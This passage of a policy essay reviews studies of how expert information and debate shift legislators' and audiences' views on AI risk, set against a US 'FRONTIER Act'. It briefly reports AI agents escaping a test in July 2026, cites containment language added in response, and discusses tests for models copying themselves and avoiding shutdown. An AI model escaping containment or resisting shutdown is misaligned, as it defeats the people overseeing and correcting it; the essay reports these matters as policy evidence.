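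The closest matches to the FRONTIER Act's text are in state law. The bill shares with SB 53 the figures of 50 people and $1 billion and, in almost the same words, the rule that a developer must count fine-tuning towards the compute threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 4 × 10^25 to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Experts therefore influenced Congress largely through California's legislature, where their ideas had already survived hearings and opposition. The June comments are the best evidence of more direct influence, because Peters acknowledged them and the sponsors changed the bill afterwards.

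Sponsors also acknowledged the incidents. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used the July escape to argue for the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, but she had already supported the June draft. The incident gave her a new argument for an existing position, which is symbolic use in Weiss's sense.

The second half of the explanation is less accurate. The July incident also led to a policy option. After it, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, asked for new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Much of September's urgency also came from experts. The Senate talks owed more to the resignation of Coxon, a researcher, than to a cyberattack, and his resignation got the attention of Senate leaders when that month's panel talks had not.

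## What experiments show about expert argument and changed minds

No one can observe what Congress would have done in the summer of 2026 if Jacob Coxon had not resigned, or if no one had commented on Obernolte and Trahan's draft. But researchers can answer smaller questions of this kind by randomly choosing which legislators hear from an expert and comparing them with the rest. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the contact is the likely cause. Few of these experiments concern AI, and most measure something that happens long before a vote.

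### An email about AI to every state legislator

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office got a story about AI, expert information, or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each type of email came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers then counted clicks on the links, as well as sign-ups for and attendance at a webinar for legislators that December.

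Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. A later article by the same researchers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), reports that this was true in both parties. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any AI law.

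A click shows that somebody in the office was curious, and that person may have been an aide. The percentages are relative, so the effects may be smaller than they sound. If 50 of every 1,000 offices click on the control email, a 28% increase means that 64 click on the expert one. If one in ten of those 14 extra readers studies the fact sheet closely, and one in three of the close readers changes her view of a bill, then roughly one legislator in 2,000 has changed her mind because of the expert information. Part of the increase may also have come from a dull control email, which offered little except a link to the think tank's website.

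The experiment also dates from 2021, when most legislators had never dealt with an AI bill, and those in the states newest to the issue were the most responsive. Legislators who have since heard from OpenAI, Meta and a dozen advocacy groups may be harder to interest, and may also have become more partisan. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states to study how a new subject like AI turns into a party issue. But a survey cannot show whether the emails would still work equally well with both parties.

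In a longer email trial during the pandemic, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) sent research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees, up to 75 emails each over a year, and sent nothing to another 1,016. They then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for research language such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Legislators on the mailing list wrote 24% more posts with such language than those who were not. They also used far more technical terms, but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge.

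Counting phrases cannot distinguish good uses of research from bad ones, because a legislator who writes "data shows that masks work" gets the same score as one who writes "data shows that masks are useless". A less prominent figure in the same article better shows what mass emails achieve. Each mailing led on average to about two substantial exchanges with a legislator or aide, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. That is few for a list of this size, but one invitation to testify may matter more to an expert than hundreds of clicks.

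### From a briefing to a bill

Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring persuasion in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), which randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals. He says in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he briefed about 75 members of an unnamed Southern legislature on bills chosen at random from a set of 16. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment, apparently this one, in which a nonpartisan technical briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill.

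This is the best evidence here that expert information can change a legislator's position. The bills each legislator heard about were chosen at random, so prior sympathy cannot explain the result. But the 60% comes from a single legislature and is another relative figure, which a rise from 10 supporters in 100 to 16 would produce. A member who has barely heard of a bill can also take a position on it without contradicting herself or offending anyone. By August 2024, a California legislator deciding on SB 1047 had letters from Meta, Google and much of the AI safety movement, and one more neutral briefing would probably have mattered much less.

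Crowley, Scott and colleagues tried a more personal approach in Congress in 2019. Their trial, described in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, covered 96 offices and 226 researchers. Trained staff asked an office what it was working on in child and family policy, then matched it with researchers who knew the subject. They also set up meetings, which could lead to fact sheets, testimony or comments on draft bills. Offices in the control group got publicly available research materials but no matched researchers.

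Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and coders found research language in 108 of them. The matched offices were 23.3% more likely than the control offices to introduce at least one bill with research language. A later summary, Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), reported this as "23% more bills", which is a different claim because the original result counts an office only once even if it introduced ten such bills.

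The effect involves only a few offices. About 65% of offices across both groups introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were equal in size and 23.3% is a relative increase, roughly 28 control offices did so, compared with 35 matched ones. If Crowley and colleagues meant percentage points, which their wording allows, the difference was about 11 offices. The coders also defined research use generously, counting even a call for a study. By that standard, a bill that told an agency to study AI risk for two years would count as using research even if its author had read none.

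In the trial, matched offices did not introduce more bills on children and families than the others did, so the researchers seem to have changed how offices wrote their bills without moving the subject up the agenda. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that outsiders help legislators with work the legislators already want to do. In surveys, staff in matched offices valued research 7% more for understanding issues, which Weiss calls conceptual use, but not more for making decisions or defending positions. Some may have answered politely because the programme had just helped them.

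The programme also affected the researchers. Those who got only standard training became less engaged with policy during the trial, while those in the programme stayed engaged and learned more about the lobbying rules. If this also applies to AI, programmes that bring specialists to Washington may have as much effect on which experts stay involved as on legislators.

*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for bills on substance abuse and human trafficking, and for state legislation, which makes it less likely that the findings are due to chance. But the same team designed the programme, ran it and evaluated the results, so an independent trial on AI bills would be more persuasive.

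### The research each party cites

Citations leave a record that goes back decades, so researchers can study them without running an experiment. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, April 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang analysed 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite one as those from right-leaning think tanks.

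To check whether Democrats had simply run committees at times when science mattered more, Furnas and colleagues looked at committees that switched from one party to the other. When Democrats took over from Republicans, a committee cited science 196 more times on average in the following two-year term. This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison, though an election that changes control of a committee also changes its agenda.

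The parties also cite different papers on the same subject. Furnas and colleagues compare two documents on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and the other from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The first cited research on who gains from a higher wage, while the second cited almost only research on lost jobs. Of the 62 papers cited, one appeared in both documents. Furnas and Wang's 2026 study confirmed that the two parties rarely cite the same work. It covered almost 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*.

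Advocates can also cite evidence selectively in debates over frontier AI. A supporter of a bill can cite the trial in which AI models greatly helped novices with tasks done at a computer, while an opponent can cite the one in which nearly all novices failed in the laboratory even with AI. Both citations would be accurate, but a committee that heard only one would be misinformed.

Trust may explain some of the gap. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional aides, officials and lobbyists. Among the Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans. Republicans are therefore less likely to trust a panel of professors from the start.

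A citation is weak evidence of influence. The committee documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so a paper can be counted because an outside expert cited it, even if no member read it. The data also don't show whether a paper shaped a bill or an aide added it afterwards. Furnas and colleagues warn that Republicans may rely on other evidence, although a preliminary check of hearing witnesses did not support this. They also left out centrist think tanks, which probably makes think tanks as a whole look more divided than they are.

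### Eight weeks of argument between experts

Few legislators will ever have time to spend a week on AI risk. If argument alone could settle disagreements about it, it should work best on people who have that time and are good at weighing evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has tested this twice with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests.

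*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists argued for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Although participants had incentives to share their best arguments, "neither side materially moved the other's views".

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, debated online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried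 participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each median had moved toward the other by about a fifth of its starting value, but the worried group's was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the other side's arguments. The study had no control group, so some of the movement might have happened anyway, as AI was constantly in the news that spring.

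Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups put the chance of AI that beats humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every field
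- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some severely bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. The median date by which sceptics expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was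 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

With 22 participants, the results may depend heavily on who took part. Open Philanthropy funded the project and its staff helped find the worried specialists, so members of that group were probably more committed to their views than a random sample of AI researchers would be. The forecasts also concerned the survival of humanity, whereas most of the bills define catastrophe as about 50 casualties or a large financial loss. Participants who could not agree about humanity's survival might still have converged on the chance of a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network.

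Lawmakers still cannot tell from later events which group to trust. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*, a follow-up to the earlier tournament, compares forecasts on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. This is weak evidence against optimism that depended on slow progress, but almost no evidence about whether fast progress ends badly.

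### Two audiences

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, poll the audience before and after each event. On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, which implies that about 64% agreed afterwards.

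The voting system failed on the night, so the organisers had to ask for final votes by email. Early accounts gave the final figure as 61%, but commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an online discussion of the result, noted that the organisers had since posted the tallied votes and that the change was small. Even a slight difference between the people who answered the email and those who had voted in the hall could alone account for the three-point change.

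The votes measure only the net swing, which is the difference between the numbers of people who moved each way, so they cannot support the claim in a summary on the organisers' site, Munk Debates (2023), that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. If 10% of each camp had switched sides, the supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, and their share would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%. That is close to the recorded result, yet 10% of the audience would have changed their minds, and both teams would have been equally persuasive. The side that starts with a majority has more people to lose, so a small swing against it is weak evidence that it argued badly.

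A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), avoided this problem by matching each person's answers from before and after the talk. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

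About 180 people attended, and 89 of them gave before and after answers that could be matched. Those 89 people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The size of the change depended on how much people already knew, as the table shows.

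| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The row for experts rests on two people who changed their answers. The other rows show a clearer pattern, but the study has serious weaknesses. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have answered as they thought was expected. The survey was taken right after the event, so the effect could have faded within a week. The audience was also unusual, because its median estimate before the talk was in the range of 40 to 60%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023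 gave a median of 5%.

Even so, the pattern is plausible, and it matters for legislatures because most members are new to AI. Similarly, states without AI laws responded most to the Schiffs' emails, and newcomers at Harvard became much more confident in their answers after about an hour with one main speaker. If legislators react the same way, the first expert they hear could matter more than the tenth, and who pays for introductory briefings and fellowships is a reasonable concern. The pattern also suggests that Carnegie's public debate on SB 1047, held after months of argument, came too late to change the minds of people who had followed the bill closely.

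### The use of a debate that changes few minds

The adversarial collaboration was designed to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Participants looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theory did not move the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would change their views. The worried group said it would be reassured if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

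Even the best cruxes would not have ended the dispute. The institute estimated that one of the strongest would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that evaluators find a dangerous ability by 2030 at 40%. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if they found it and lower it to 23% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.10% and the chance of the finding at 10%, and would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. If evaluators find nothing, the gap shrinks by about two points. If they find the ability, the sceptic's estimate becomes more than five times as high, but the gap grows by about two and a half points because the worried expert's estimate rises by more.

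For a legislator, the size of the gap may matter less than whether both experts have a reason to want the test done. In this example they do, because both would learn something from it, even though neither expects to be won over. Rules that make developers test their models and publish the results can therefore appeal to people who disagree about nearly everything else. A licensing system or a pause is harder to agree on because its value depends on the disputed forecasts.

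The institute also found that the two groups mostly cared about different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about progress in making AI systems safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Evidence on common subjects of debate, such as AI's near-term economic effects, would have changed few forecasts in either group. A hearing focused on those subjects would not address what divides the experts. Asking each witness which test result would change their advice, and by how much, would be more useful than asking for a p(doom), as Schumer did.

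One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be reasonable, since a respected colleague's change of view is evidence, but it also suggests that people hold these beliefs partly as members of a group. If so, a public debate between two camps may be a poor setting for changing anyone's mind, because the speakers' allies are watching.

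None of these experiments tested whether a clearer account of a disagreement leads to better legislation. Any benefit also depends on someone writing that account down. The Munk audience's votes gave two percentages but no record of which argument changed anyone's mind. The 22 forecasters left a list of questions that people can check. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026, which is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. Asking the same people the same questions now would show whether such evidence changes their views as much as they predicted.
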